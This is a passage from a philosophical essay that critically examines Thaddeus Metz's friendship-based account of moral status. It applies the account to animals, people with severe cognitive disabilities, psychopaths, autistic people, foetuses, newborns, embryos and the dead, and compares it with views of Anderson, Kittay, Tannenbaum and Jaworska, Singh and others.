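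Metz replies that there may be some reason to redirect or even kill a predator to save its prey, but a weightier reason to leave it alone if its ecosystem keeps more animals alive. He explicitly postpones discussing the intuition that wilderness matters. As it stands, his answer makes the case for wilderness depend on how well the animals in it fare. If the same animals could live longer and better lives in enclosures, his argument would seem to favour the enclosures.

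### Maj's charge of double standards

In *The Animal Other in Thaddeus Metz's Modal Ubuntu Ethics*, Maj (2019) accuses Metz of anthropocentrism, speciesism and double standards. Some of these objections rest on a misunderstanding, because Maj sometimes takes Metz to base an animal's status on whether people actually choose to care for it.

Maj mainly objects that animals get their status passively, by reference to a capacity that Metz thinks only human beings fully have. Kai Horsthemke, who wrote the first book on animals in African ethics, makes a similar objection. Metz replies that anthropocentrism is the view that only human beings matter for their own sake, and he rejects that view. He answers the charge of speciesism by saying again that moral status depends on capacities, not species.

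Horsthemke sometimes uses "anthropocentrism" more broadly, for any view that gives humans special worth. Metz's account is anthropocentric in that sense, but so is every account on which people matter more than pigs. The label therefore adds nothing to the disagreement about whether people matter more.

The charge of double standards has more force. Maj asks about practices that matter to a culture and harm animals, and calls the human interests involved "medium". For example, a family might slaughter an ox to honour its ancestors although it has plenty of other food. We would not let the family kill a person for this purpose, however much the ritual meant to them. Metz can say that this is what a difference in status amounts to, but that does not settle the hard case of whether the family may kill the ox. He thinks the answer depends on how important the practice is to people's conception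 of themselves and how much it harms the animals. That is sensible, but two people who accept his theory could agree about both facts and still disagree about the ox.

Maj also imagines driving a car without brakes and having to hit either a psychopathic murderer or Maj's own dog, Max. Maj would save Max. Metz guesses that he would too, if the psychopathy were extreme and the man likely to kill again, but he does not infer that the two have the same status. He points instead to the driver's special obligation to his pet and duty to prevent harm to the man's future victims. This is a fair reply, but we should be careful with Metz's own examples for the same reason. The pig and the reader also differ in more than status, since the reader is a fellow human being who might expect some loyalty.

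### Whether great apes can give friendship

Metz has changed his mind a little about great apes. In 2012 he cited the primatologist Frans de Waal for evidence that chimpanzees and gorillas coordinate their behaviour, show sympathy and act on it. In 2017 he was more doubtful. Horsthemke had listed apes, dogs, dolphins, elephants and crows among the animals that can act for the sake of others, and Metz replied that nobody had yet shown that an animal is aware of another's mind, as opposed to having a sense of itself. In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, he attributes "rudimentary" concern for others to some primates but dignity only to human beings, adding that apes would have full status if they turned out to act robustly for others' sake. By 2025 he thought that chimpanzees might well be an exception among animals.

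Experiments on whether chimpanzees help others have had mixed results. In a 2007 study by Felix Warneken and colleagues, chimpanzees handed a person a stick he was trying to reach, whether or not they got a reward and even when it took some effort. They also unfastened a door so that another chimpanzee could get to food. In a 2005 study by Joan Silk and colleagues, chimpanzees could choose between food for themselves alone and the same food plus some for a neighbour. They did not choose the generous option more often when a neighbour was there to benefit.

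There is now better evidence that apes know something about other minds. In 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often and more quickly when their human partner had not seen where it was. This suggests that bonobos can tell when someone doesn't know something they know. But the pointing was not generous, because the partner then gave the treat to the bonobo.

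Metz's definition requires both awareness of another's mind and restraint for the sake of what the other wants. The bonobos showed something like that awareness, and Warneken's chimpanzees perhaps showed a modest amount of restraint, since they gave up little by handing over a stick. So it seems reasonable to treat great apes as partial subjects of friendship. It is less clear what status that gives them. Metz suggested in 2017 that beings who can be subjects to a much lesser degree than we can would have a somewhat lower status, which would place them between us and dogs.

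Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, mentions a hypothetical choice about whether to perform dreadful experiments on a few thousand chimpanzees if this would produce drugs that save millions of people from AIDS. If chimpanzees have partial status, even a high partial status, Metz's second rule seems to allow the experiments, provided there is no other way to get the drugs. If they have full status, the rule no longer favours the patients, and experimenting on chimpanzees would be as hard to justify as experimenting on people. What we may do to chimpanzees would then depend on whether their concern for others is rudimentary or robust, and animals seem unlikely to fit neatly into either category.

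### Animals that people can live with

Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, gives relationships a different role. She argues that an animal's rights depend partly on its capacities, but also on what human agents are like and on the relationships that we "do and can have" with the animal.

In one of her examples, a parrot can learn as much language as a toddler. It would be absurd to say that the parrot has a right to language lessons, although every child has that right. Part of the reason is that parrots live perfectly well without language, whereas human beings need it to live with one another. So interests matter as well as capacities, and an animal's interests depend on the normal life of its species.

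Anderson then considers animals that do need our help, a pod of wild dolphins that will starve unless people feed them. We might feed them out of sympathy or to protect the ecosystem, but she denies that each dolphin has a right to food from us. A toddler does have such a right, which Anderson connects with the toddler's membership of human society.

Metz would probably say that the dolphins have moral status because we could befriend them, and that solidarity with them would involve feeding them. If we could easily feed them, letting them starve would look like neglecting their urgent interests for the sake of our trivial ones. He need not say that they have a right to be fed, since he uses "animal rights" mainly to mean direct duties not to harm animals seriously. But he seems committed to a direct duty to help, which Anderson's argument leaves out.

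The two views are closer on pets. Metz thinks that actual relationships give us reasons to help the other party beyond those that come from moral status. So a man must feed his own dog before a stray, even though the dogs have the same status. Anderson thinks the dog's rights themselves depend on the relationship. Metz's view has the advantage that the stray's claim not to be tortured doesn't depend on whether it has ever belonged to anyone.

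Anderson's discussion also helps Metz address wild animals. She thinks animals generally benefit from using the skills typical of their species, and that bears in zoos get bored because they cannot forage. Partly for this reason, rangers at Yellowstone National Park were right to stop feeding grizzly bears. If so, a friend of the bears would often leave them in the wild. This reasoning is much weaker for the animals that predators eat, whose lives in the wild may be very short.

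She also connects rights with the capacity for reciprocity. A dog can learn and follow the rules of a household, while the rats in a grain store cannot make an agreement with the farmer. This is a reason to treat them differently, even if the rats can suffer just as much. For Metz, this difference would matter only if it made rats much harder to befriend, or if the farmer's family needed the grain.

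Not every relational view requires reciprocity. In *Relational equality and the status of animals*, Magaña and Cass argue that laws and social norms can place animals in a hierarchy even if animals cannot treat us as equals or understand their position. As a comparison, they note that the caste system wrongs Dalit children before the children have a developed sense of self-respect. They suggest that even if animals are not our moral equals, society may still owe them a social position proportionate to their moral status. On this view, relationships could shape what justice for animals requires, but it remains open whether animals' moral status also comes from relationships.

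## Human beings who cannot return friendship

Some human beings, mainly people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, can receive friendship but may never be able to return it. On Metz's account they can only be objects of friendship, so they have partial moral status, as dogs and pigs do. But he thinks their status is considerably higher than a dog's or a pig's, even if the animal has the same mental capacities. A theory that bases moral status on mental capacities alone cannot allow this difference, so their case is an important test of whether including relationships improves a theory of moral status.

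### Whom the debate is about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability concerns people with "radical cognitive disabilities". These disabilities begin at birth or early in life and limit or prevent the development of abilities that philosophers often tie to full moral status, such as awareness of oneself over time or the ability to act on reasons. Few philosophers deny that people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities have these abilities.

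Philosophers disagree about whether anyone fits this description. Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher who writes about disability and care, sees no reason to assume that anyone does. Jeff McMahan replies that because the brain develops gradually before and after birth, its development has very probably stopped in some people before they acquired the abilities in question. Even if he is right, these people are very hard to identify, because someone who cannot speak or control her movements may understand far more than she can show.

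Metz instead asks whether someone can identify with others and act for their sake, which may not take much intelligence. A man who cannot count or plan for next week may still notice that his sister is crying and bring her his blanket. If he does this for her sake, he is probably a subject of friendship and has full status. Only people who lack such concern altogether have the lower status.

### The argument from marginal cases

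Suppose that a woman called Rosa enjoys music and warm baths and hates loud noises, but has no idea that other people have feelings, and that a certain dog can think, feel and remember just as much as she can. Most people believe that Rosa has a higher moral status than the dog. According to the argument from marginal cases, it is hard to see what could justify this difference, given their equal mental abilities, except the fact that Rosa is human. Relying on that fact alone looks like speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species that critics compare with racism.

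According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is broad agreement that scientists may do harmful research on primates if it could contribute significantly to human health and they minimize the harm. People with cognitive disabilities, however, cannot take part in potentially harmful research unless they are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and their legal representatives consent. These protections cover even someone who understands the research no better than a monkey does.

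The argument shows at most that we should treat Rosa and the dog more alike, which we could do by treating dogs better or Rosa worse. Most philosophers who use it want better treatment for animals. McMahan thinks our beliefs about animals need more revision than our beliefs about people with severe disabilities, but he would revise both. One of his examples is an infant with anencephaly, who lacks most of the brain from birth and cannot be conscious. He argues that if killing this infant were seriously wrong, killing an animal with no capacity for consciousness would be too, and he finds that conclusion unacceptable.

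Resisting the argument requires a relevant difference between Rosa and a dog. Kagan has proposed that someone like Rosa could have had the mental capacities of a typical human being, whereas a dog could not. DeGrazia objects that this makes her a victim of bad luck, and it is unclear why bad luck should raise anyone's moral status.

### A status between animals and other people

Metz answers that two beings can be alike in themselves and still differ in how fully characteristic human beings can befriend them. People can include Rosa in a "we", cooperate with her, sympathise with her and help her for her own sake. Metz thinks they can do all this much more readily with her than with a dog, and that the difference is large enough to place her above the dog in moral status. She ranks below most people because she cannot befriend anyone in return.

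The table shows how Metz compares his theory with its main rivals. "Kantian" here means theories that base status on rationality or autonomy.

| | Typical adult | Extreme psychopath | Rosa | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | Full | Full | None | None |
| Utilitarian | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Metz | Full | Partial, but high | Partial, but high | Partial, and lower |

Metz gives two kinds of evidence that people are more able to befriend Rosa than to befriend an animal. In 2012 he pointed out that we do much more for people with severe mental disabilities than for animals. In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, he adds that the biological, psychological and social nature of people with these disabilities is more like ours than any animal's.

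The psychological part of this can still help Metz, even though Rosa's mind is by hypothesis no more developed than the dog's, because two equally simple minds can differ in kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people with cognitive disabilities often have typically human preferences in food, clothing and company. Other people also greet them with gestures, expressions and speech that they do not use with animals, and this can bring out unexpected responses. This supports Metz's claim that human beings find it easier to relate to one another.

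Still, the comparison with a dog doesn't favour Rosa in every respect. We can support a being's goals only if it has some. A dog wants to explore, play and greet its owner, while Rosa may want very little. But we probably find it easier to sympathise with Rosa, because we can read her face, and to think of her as one of us. Without a rule for combining these conditions, we can't tell whether the overall difference is large. It would be smaller for someone with less awareness than Rosa. An infant who could never be conscious would presumably have no moral status, since nobody could make the infant's life go better or worse.

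### Whether this status is too high

Molefe argues that doing more for someone does not show that she has a higher status. Parents do more for their own daughter than for other children, but that does not make her more important. He also thinks that Metz's reasoning is circular, because we do more for people with severe disabilities partly because we already believe that they have a higher status than animals. And some people do more for their pets than for people with severe disabilities. Molefe imagines a woman who treats her pet much better than her maid's daughter, whose mental capacities are no greater than the pet's.

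In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz replies that he was writing about what characteristic human beings do for a whole kind of being, not what one person does for another. What they do is evidence of what they are able to do, and status depends on that ability. This reply also seems to answer the charge of circularity. Even if people cared for Rosa only because they had a mistaken belief about her status, their care would still show that human beings can befriend her.

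But Metz also has to show that people are much less able to befriend dogs, and the evidence for this is weaker because people may do less for animals than they could. What people do for each kind of being also changes over time. For much of the twentieth century, many countries kept people with severe disabilities in large institutions where they had little company, while families shared their homes with dogs. An observer at that time could have used the same kind of evidence to argue that dogs were easier to befriend.

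Maj and Molefe find the appeal to similarity speciesist. Metz denies this, because a non-human being with a nature like ours would have the same status as Rosa if we could befriend it as well as we can befriend her. This answers the usual charge of speciesism well, since on his view Rosa's species does not count in itself.

However, much of what makes Rosa easier to befriend may be her face, voice and body. Suppose that an animal had a mind exactly like hers but looked like a giant crab. People would find it much harder to feel close to, so it might well have a lower status on Metz's account. Metz left open a version of this problem in 2012, when he did not settle whether his theory entails that cuter animals have a higher status than ugly ones.

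Metz does not let one person's disgust lower a being's status, so it would be odd for a fondness for human faces to raise it. He could reply that the fondness, unlike the disgust, is part of human nature. That reply would make his ranking consistent, but it would not explain why the crab-like animal's pain or fear should matter less than Rosa's.

### Whether it is too low

Other critics think Metz ranks Rosa too low. Samuel and Fayemi (2020), in *A Critique of Thaddeus Metz's Modal Relational Account of Moral Status*, object to basing moral status on a capacity. Metz quotes them as saying that his approach would "support the domination of humans who are incapacitated", and complains that they do not explain what domination means. He points out that his theory already forbids people to hunt animals for sport or hurt them to test cosmetics, and that doing such things to Rosa would be even worse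 because her status is higher. He adds that we have a particular responsibility for people like her, because human persons brought them into existence and they cannot meet their own needs.

This reply mainly covers cases in which other people have only something trivial to gain. When urgent interests conflict, Metz puts those of people with full status before Rosa's, and Rosa's before an animal's. His example is a public hospital that can save only one of two patients, one who can befriend others and one who has no awareness of other people. He thinks the hospital should save the first rather than flip a coin.

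Many people would not. But the first patient may also have more to lose. Some utilitarians argue that she should come first because she has desires about her life as a whole, which they think matter more than desires about particular moments. Metz asks what they would say about a normal person without such desires, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson. Presumably Strawson should not have to wait behind other patients. But even without such desires, he could lose friendships and work he enjoys, so his case does not show that the difference in what the patients would lose is unimportant.

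As in the bus case, the test is better when the stakes are equal. Suppose both patients are in equal agony from similar burns and the hospital has only one dose of morphine. Relief from agony is surely an urgent interest, so Metz's theory implies that the first patient should get the dose. Here it does seem right to flip a coin. If so, what each patient would lose by dying probably explains much of our reaction to the original case.

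The hospital example also involves only a failure to save someone. Metz thinks it is right to shoot a pig if this is necessary to feed a person, because the pig has a lower status. Rosa also has a lower status than most people. If someone were starving and there were no pig, the same reasoning would seem to allow shooting Rosa to feed him, which almost nobody would accept. The same problem arises for painful medical experiments that could save many lives.

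Metz could reply that Rosa's status is high enough to protect her against killing, or that our responsibility for her rules it out. Either reply may be right, but he would need to add something to his theory, because giving priority to the urgent interests of people with full status does not by itself protect Rosa any better than the pig. This is perhaps the most serious worry about domination.

Disability scholars object to the whole discussion as well as to its conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them find comparisons between disabled people and animals unnecessary and offensive. They also warn that readers will mistake philosophers' imaginary cases for descriptions of real people. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue that we are more confident that all human beings are equal than in any argument against it. Others reply that even firm convictions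 need scrutiny, especially if they conflict with other firm convictions.

One practical response is to presume that every human being has full moral status, because people tend to underestimate those with cognitive disabilities and a mistake could have terrible consequences. Metz could accept this as a policy for hospitals and courts without changing his theory. But if the presumption rested only on our ignorance, better tests could one day remove it for people like Rosa, so it would not satisfy those who believe that she is our equal.

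### Extreme psychopaths

An extreme psychopath, in Metz's sense, is completely unable to care about others for their own sake. Unlike Rosa, he may be highly intelligent. Kantians who base status on rationality have to give him full status, but Metz gives him the same middle status as Rosa. A murderer keeps his full status if he was able to care about his victims but chose not to.

Metz argues that people can befriend even extreme psychopaths much more fully than they can befriend dogs. When we learn that most of them suffered horrific abuse as children, we feel for them and want to punish them less, though we still keep them locked up to protect others. This is good evidence that people can sympathise with them. It is less clear that people can enjoy a sense of togetherness with them, because it is hard to feel close to someone who might exploit you at any moment, and a friendly dog is easier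 to trust.

The hospital example is also more revealing if one patient is a psychopath who has never broken the law. He may have as many plans and as many years ahead of him as the other patient, so the other patient would no longer have more to lose. On Metz's theory, the hospital should still save the other patient first. A doctor who did this because of a personality test would seem to be treating the psychopath unfairly. Metz accepts that not everyone shares his intuition about such people, and this case suggests that the Kantians may be right about them.

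It is also uncertain how many people fit the description. In a 2013 brain-imaging study, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed films of hands touching each other lovingly or painfully to violent offenders with psychopathy and to other men. When the offenders simply watched, their brains responded less than the other men's. The difference shrank a lot when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. Perhaps some psychopaths can empathise but usually don't, which would make their obstacle look contingent. But a person can sense another's pain without caring about it, so the study does not show that psychopaths are capable of solidarity.

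### Autism

Metz denies that his view of psychopaths threatens the status of autistic people who have trouble with empathy, at least "higher" functioning people such as Temple Grandin, an autistic American animal scientist. His evidence comes from *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, a 2002 article by the philosopher Jeanette Kennett. He accepts that such people are comparatively incapable of empathetic awareness and sympathetic emotion, but argues that they can coordinate with others, do what is likely to benefit others and act for others' sake. Since only large differences in capacity affect status in his view, he concludes that many autistic people have the same dignity as everyone else.

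The claim about empathy now looks too simple. Psychologists commonly distinguish working out what someone feels from being moved by it, and the evidence that autistic people have difficulty is stronger for the first than for the second. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that misunderstanding can go both ways, because non-autistic people often fail to understand autistic people too. He called this the "double empathy problem".

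A 2025 study by Catherine Crompton and colleagues supports Metz's claim about coordination. Participants passed information from one person to the next in groups of autistic adults, non-autistic adults or both, and the three kinds of group did about equally well. The study tested communication rather than sympathy, so it does not show that autistic people care about others as much as other people do. But together with Milton's point, it suggests that Metz could defend autistic people's full moral status without conceding so much about empathy.

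His argument is less reassuring for autistic people who also have severe intellectual disabilities. They rarely take part in experiments like Crompton's, which require participants to follow instructions and remember what they hear. If they seem unable to act for others' sake, Metz's theory may give them the same middle status it gives Rosa, and the risk of underestimating them is just as great.

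Metz also faces a problem about what being a subject of friendship requires. Kennett used autism to argue that a person can be a moral agent without much empathy, by caring about doing what she has reason to do. Such a person might help a neighbour out of duty while feeling little sympathy for him. But Metz defines solidarity as including sympathy. If full status requires sympathy, Metz has to rank this person below others, although she treats them well. If it doesn't, acting for others out of duty is enough, which would bring his theory closer to Kant's.

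### Kittay on relations of care

Kittay, unlike Metz, wants to show that people like Rosa have full moral status. Her work draws on her experience of raising her daughter, Sesha, who was born with very severe cognitive disabilities. Her 1999 book *Love's Labor* bases an account of equality on the idea that each of us is "some mother's child". None of us would have survived without someone to look after us, and anyone who treats a person as worthless also dismisses the work of those who cared for her. Kittay's later work stresses a person's place in a network of human relationships, such as being someone's daughter.

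This account does not require Rosa to reason or to act for the sake of others, so it avoids the objection that Metz ranks her too low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittay has also appealed to the capacity to give and receive love. That criterion might include people who are affectionate but do not understand others well enough to help them. Under Metz's definition, affection alone does not make someone a subject of friendship.

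Care-based views can seem to make Rosa's status depend on luck. If only her relatives' duties protected her, she would lose that protection when they died or abandoned her. Kittay can say that Rosa never stops being someone's child, but a calf is also its mother's child. To put Rosa above the calf, Kittay has to give special weight to human relationships, which brings back the charge of speciesism. If she relies on love instead, she may have to include affectionate dogs and exclude the least responsive human beings.

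Herring, in *The Value of Relationships*, also wants to start from people with profound disabilities instead of treating them as exceptions. He argues that their lives show that the highest moral status comes from relationships of care and mutual dependence, and that someone alone on an island with a huge library and a good gym would be morally impoverished. The castaway's life may be worse for being alone, but if moral status comes from actual relationships, she also has no moral status, just like the hermit.

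Kittay's main opponent is McMahan, who bases moral status on an individual's psychology. *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* suggests that discussing the convictions behind their views would be more useful than trying to prove that either side has the absolute truth. Such a discussion might help them understand each other, but Rosa's doctors would still have to decide whether to treat her as an equal.

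### Rearing someone as a person

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) argue that some human beings have a higher status than animals with similar minds because these humans can take part in "person-rearing relationships". In these relationships, one individual brings up another with the aim of making her a person with sophisticated mental capacities.

Suppose a father guides the hand of Tom, his severely disabled son, as they lay the table. On his own, Tom would only be moving a spoon, but because his father is bringing him up to share in family life, the movement can also be an incomplete way of helping to prepare a meal. Tannenbaum and Jaworska think the capacity for such activities has the same type of value as the capacities that give typical adults their high status. A dog that carries a spoon is not helping in this sense, because nobody could reasonably try to bring it up as a person.

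However, nobody can give Tom the capacities of a typical adult either. According to Timmerman and Fischer (2019) in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, Tannenbaum and Jaworska reply that a goal can be either something one tries to achieve or a standard that guides one towards the next best thing. Tom's father cannot expect him to become an independent adult, but he can use independent adulthood as a standard when deciding what to teach him. This is reasonable because the father ought to help Tom flourish, and a human being, unlike a dog, needs the capacities of a typical adult to flourish fully.

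The theory requires only the capacity for such a relationship, so an abandoned child keeps her status. This answers the objection about luck. The theory also answers the argument from marginal cases, because it gives a reason for ranking Tom above a dog with a similar mind without treating his species as important in itself. But it requires that Tom be able to imitate the activities of typical adults in some form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requirement excludes people with only rudimentary awareness, who may include Rosa.

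Timmerman and Fischer argue that the theory fails because it depends on what it takes for someone to flourish. This might depend on what is good for normal members of her species. They imagine Anomaly, a girl who has human parents but whose own DNA has mutated so much that she belongs to a new species. She looks human, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. Since this is normal for her species, she does not need further capacities to flourish. The theory then implies that she has a lower status than a human child with the same mind and prospects, which is very hard to believe.

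Tannenbaum and Jaworska could define species by appearance instead, so that Anomaly would count as human. But Timmerman and Fischer object that looking human should not matter morally. Defining species by descent would not help either, because if a woman gave birth to a puppy, it would not have the interests of a human child.

The other possibility is that flourishing depends on the highest capacities that an individual's genes have ever given her the potential to develop. Hadit and Neverdid are two equally disabled babies. Hadit had the genetic potential for typical adult capacities, but something went wrong in her development. Neverdid never had that potential because of a genetic defect, so she would have a lower status than Hadit. Tannenbaum and Jaworska seem willing to accept this result.

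Timmerman and Fischer find this arbitrary, since doctors may one day be able to correct such defects. They also imagine a scientist who edits a puppy's genes so that he could develop into a person, but soon changes her mind and reverses the edit. The puppy, named Briefly, grows up as an ordinary dog. It seems absurd that having had this potential for such a short time should raise his moral status. But if it does not, it is unclear why Hadit's lost potential should raise hers.

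Metz's account avoids these problems. People could befriend Anomaly as readily as a human child with the same mind, so the two children have the same status. The same is true of Hadit and Neverdid. Briefly's short spell of greater potential makes no difference, because as an adult he is no easier to befriend than any other dog. But Anomaly keeps her status partly because she looks human. If the mutation had given her the body of a giant crab and left her mind unchanged, she would probably have a lower status on Metz's account, even though she would feel pain and fear as before.

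## Embryos, newborns and the dead

A boy born this morning at 39 weeks was a foetus yesterday, with almost the same brain and the same ability to feel pain. On any theory that bases moral status on internal properties, his status can hardly have changed overnight. On Metz's account it may have risen, because people can befriend a newborn much more easily than a foetus. When we compared Rosa with a dog, it was hard to tell how much depended on her human face and body. A foetus about to be born looks just like a newborn, so comparing them is a clearer test of whether relationships matter.

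### What birth changes

Babies cry, look people in the eye, take food through their mouths and are out in the world. Drawing on the care ethicist Michael Slote, Metz argued in 2012 that these things make it easier for people to include a baby in a "we", sympathise with him and help him. His argument rests on this ease of relating, not on newborns resembling us more than foetuses do. Metz thinks foetuses are by their nature "cloistered", which makes it much harder to have a relationship with them. He presents this as an empirical claim, and the difference has to be large because only large differences count on his account.

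According to Metz, other theories cannot explain why a newborn matters more than a foetus. For utilitarians, nothing relevant changes at birth if the foetus could already feel pain. Kantians have to say either that both lack moral status because neither can reason, or that both have it because both have the potential to reason.

But individualists can explain much of the rise in status before birth. *'After-birth abortion' and arguments from potential* (2012) points to capacities that emerge gradually in late foetuses and newborns, whatever their parents feel about them. On this view, late abortions are harder to justify than early ones mainly because these capacities have begun to emerge.

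Individualists can also explain why birth matters without saying that it raises the baby's moral status. Before birth, a foetus can survive only by using a particular woman's body, whereas afterwards other people can feed the baby. This difference could make some late abortions permissible, even though killing a newborn for the same reasons would be wrong.

Suppose a late foetus and a newborn are in equal pain, and a doctor has enough medicine for only one. If birth substantially raises moral status, the doctor should treat the newborn. But flipping a coin seems at least as reasonable, which suggests that a pregnant woman's claim to her own body explains more of our judgements about abortion than a change in status at birth does.

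### Whether the womb is a contingent obstacle

Metz's account also faces an internal problem. He disregards obstacles to friendship that could be removed without changing a being's nature, and the womb looks like one of them. A caesarean section takes less than an hour and moves the fetus a short distance. Solitary confinement also makes a prisoner hard to comfort, but Metz does not think it lowers the prisoner's status.

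Metz might reply that birth changes more than a baby's location, since he says foetuses and newborns differ in their "essential functions". At birth, the lungs fill with air and blood takes a new route through the heart. There may also be a mental change. In 2005 David Mellor and colleagues argued that a foetus is never awake, partly because low oxygen and chemicals from the placenta keep it in a sleep-like state. If they are right, the boy was first awake after his birth this morning. But this difference is internal, so individualists could appeal to it too. It would also be odd for Metz to rely on it, because he treats being asleep as a contingent obstacle in adults.

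Foetal surgery makes the problem more vivid. Surgeons can repair spina bifida, a gap in the spine, several months before birth. In one version of the operation, they open the womb, give the foetus pain relief, close the gap and sew up the womb so that the pregnancy can continue. While the womb is open, they can see and touch the foetus directly. It would be absurd to think that its moral status rises when they open the womb and falls when they close it. The operation also shows that people can do a great deal for a foetus before birth.

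A girl born prematurely, at 28 weeks, may be too weak to cry loudly and rarely looks at anyone. A foetus at 38 weeks has a much more developed brain. In a 2003 study by Barbara Kisilevsky and colleagues, the hearts of foetuses near term beat faster when they heard a recording of their mother's voice and slower when they heard a stranger's. If the premature girl still has a higher status than this foetus, it must be mainly because she is outside the womb. But of the differences Metz mentions, this one looks most like a contingent obstacle.

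So Metz's rule seems to give a late foetus and a newborn about the same status. This would not change his view of an abortion needed to save a woman's life. In his chapter for Soniewicka's *The Ethics of Reproductive Genetics* (2018), he says that her urgent interests come first even in the last three months of pregnancy, because she has full status and the foetus does not. The similarity in status would matter when her interests are important but not urgent. His two rules leave such conflicts open, and if he wants to treat a late foetus differently from a newborn, he would probably have to appeal to the woman's claim to her own body.

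### Singh on parents and children

A theory based on actual relationships can avoid the question of how accessible a foetus is. In *Fetuses, Newborns, and Parental Responsibility*, Singh argues that parents have special responsibilities to a newborn, who is their child, whereas a foetus is only a potential child. On this view, a couple expecting their first baby are not yet parents, just as someone who has only planted seeds does not yet own a rose garden.

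Singh replies to Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva, who argued in 2013 that killing a newborn should be permissible wherever abortion is. They thought fetuses and newborns both lack the properties that justify a right to life. Singh answers that killing one's newborn violates a parental responsibility, while abortion does not.

One might object that a pregnant woman already has responsibilities, such as not drinking. Singh thinks the woman owes this to the child who will later suffer from the damage. To show that the foetus itself is not what matters, Singh imagines a world in which women carry foetuses for ever. In that world, Singh thinks drinking would wrong no one. This is plausible for a foetus that never feels anything. But if drinking left a foetus in pain for decades, it would surely matter that nobody had prevented the pain.

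Parental responsibilities also explain too little about newborns. They give a mother a reason to feed her son, but a baby's moral status has to give everyone a reason not to kill him, including a burglar who has no parental responsibility for him. Orphans have no parents to bear these responsibilities. Singh replies that killing orphans is still wrong because consciousness and feeling also matter morally, but late foetuses may have these features too. Metz's account explains more directly why killing orphans is wrong, because people could befriend them whether or not anyone has.

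### Embryos and the choice of capacity

Metz's account gives embryos little or no moral status because they have no aims we could support and no quality of life we could improve. An embryo can live or die, but he distinguishes this from having a life that goes better or worse for the embryo itself. In 2012 he concluded that human beings have no moral status in the first two months after conception, when most abortions take place. In his chapter for Soniewicka, he wrote that the ability to feel pain begins at six months or probably a little earlier.

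People may still have indirect duties concerning early foetuses. Suppose a couple aborts a seven-week female foetus because they think girls are less intelligent than boys. Metz thinks they do not wrong the foetus, but probably wrong women and girls in general by treating them as worth less. He does not conclude that such abortions should be crimes.

Embryos lack the capacity for friendship, but most have the potential for it. Metz says he prefers capacity because he already believed that early abortion is permissible and infanticide is wrong. He suggests that people who like relational theories but think abortion and infanticide are equally wrong should probably appeal to potential instead.

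Philosophers often adjust a theory to fit their firm judgements, but the theory then gains little support from matching those judgements. In 2018 Metz presented his account's moderate view of abortion as some evidence for it. This evidence would be more persuasive if he had an independent reason to base moral status on capacity.

Singh argues that potential things do not have the same rights as actual ones, since a potential judge is not a judge. This shows that potential can count for less than capacity, but it does not show that potential counts for nothing. A crown prince cannot give a king's orders, yet he gets bodyguards because he will be king one day.

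The table compares three versions of Metz's theory. In the second, potential counts as much as capacity. In the third, which Metz does not propose, this is true only of beings that already have welfare, meaning their lives can go better or worse for them.

| | Capacity | Potential | Potential, given welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo | None, or very low | Full | None |
| Late foetus | Partial | Full | Full |
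| Newborn | Partial | Full | Full |
| Rosa | Partial, but high | Partial, but high | Partial, but high |
| Typical adult | Full | Full | Full |

As the first column shows, Metz does not give newborns full moral status, which may surprise some readers. A newborn cannot yet act for anyone's sake, so he can only be an object of friendship. If a hospital can save either a newborn or a woman of eighty, both have an urgent interest in staying alive, and Metz's second rule favours the woman. What each would lose cannot explain this verdict, since the newborn would lose far more. Many people would save the newborn, and almost nobody would think they were wrong to do so.

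If we base moral status on potential instead, newborns become our equals, but so do embryos. Embryos also rank above Rosa, who will never be able to care about others. If a clinic caught fire and a rescuer could save either Rosa or one frozen embryo, the rule would favour the embryo. That result seems much worse than ranking newborns below adults.

The third version avoids both results, though it still ranks Rosa below newborns and gives no extra status at birth. It is more complex than Metz's theory, and its defenders would have to explain why potential has no effect until a being has welfare. Perhaps this is because, until then, there is no one for whom future friendships would be good.

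### A late foetus and a chimpanzee

In 2012 Metz did not settle whether a late foetus has a lower moral status than a chimpanzee, or whether that would be a problem for his theory. Chimpanzees may be partial subjects of friendship, while a foetus cannot be a subject at all. People can also get to know a chimpanzee more easily. So on his account the chimpanzee seems to have the higher status, unless people can befriend a foetus so much more fully that this outweighs what the chimpanzee can do as a subject. Metz has no method for weighing the ability to be befriended against the ability to befriend others.

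Expectant parents often feel close to a foetus. They choose a name, paint a bedroom and talk to the bump. But much of this affection is for the child they expect to have. If this affection counts as befriending the foetus, then the foetus's potential affects its moral status after all, since parents feel this way largely because of what the foetus will become. If it does not count, the foetus is a less promising object of friendship than it first appears.

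The same question is more troubling when asked about newborns. Suppose researchers could cure a fatal disease of newborns, but only by killing several chimpanzees. People who would accept killing chimpanzees to save adults would presumably accept it to save newborns. But if chimpanzees have a higher status than newborns, their lives take priority under Metz's second rule, unless the parents' interests change the result.

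Metz could say that people can befriend newborns far more fully than they can befriend chimpanzees. This is plausible, since most people find it natural to cuddle a baby and include it in family life. If the womb is only a contingent obstacle, though, he would have to say much the same about late foetuses. That would answer the question he left open, but he would have to give up the idea that birth makes a large difference.

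### Dead bodies

A corpse cannot identify with anyone or show solidarity, and it has no goals for us to support or welfare for us to protect. Molefe objects that Metz's account therefore gives a dead human being the same status as a rock. He adds that Metz himself has said we have duties about how to treat the dead.

In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz replies that the main rival theories have the same result, because a corpse does not feel, reason or live. So the objection gives us no reason to prefer those theories, but the result may still be wrong. Metz is unsure whether dead bodies have moral status, and he relies mainly on the indirect duties from the buffalo example. Eating a corpse would wrong the family. It might also wrong the person who died, just as ignoring her will might.

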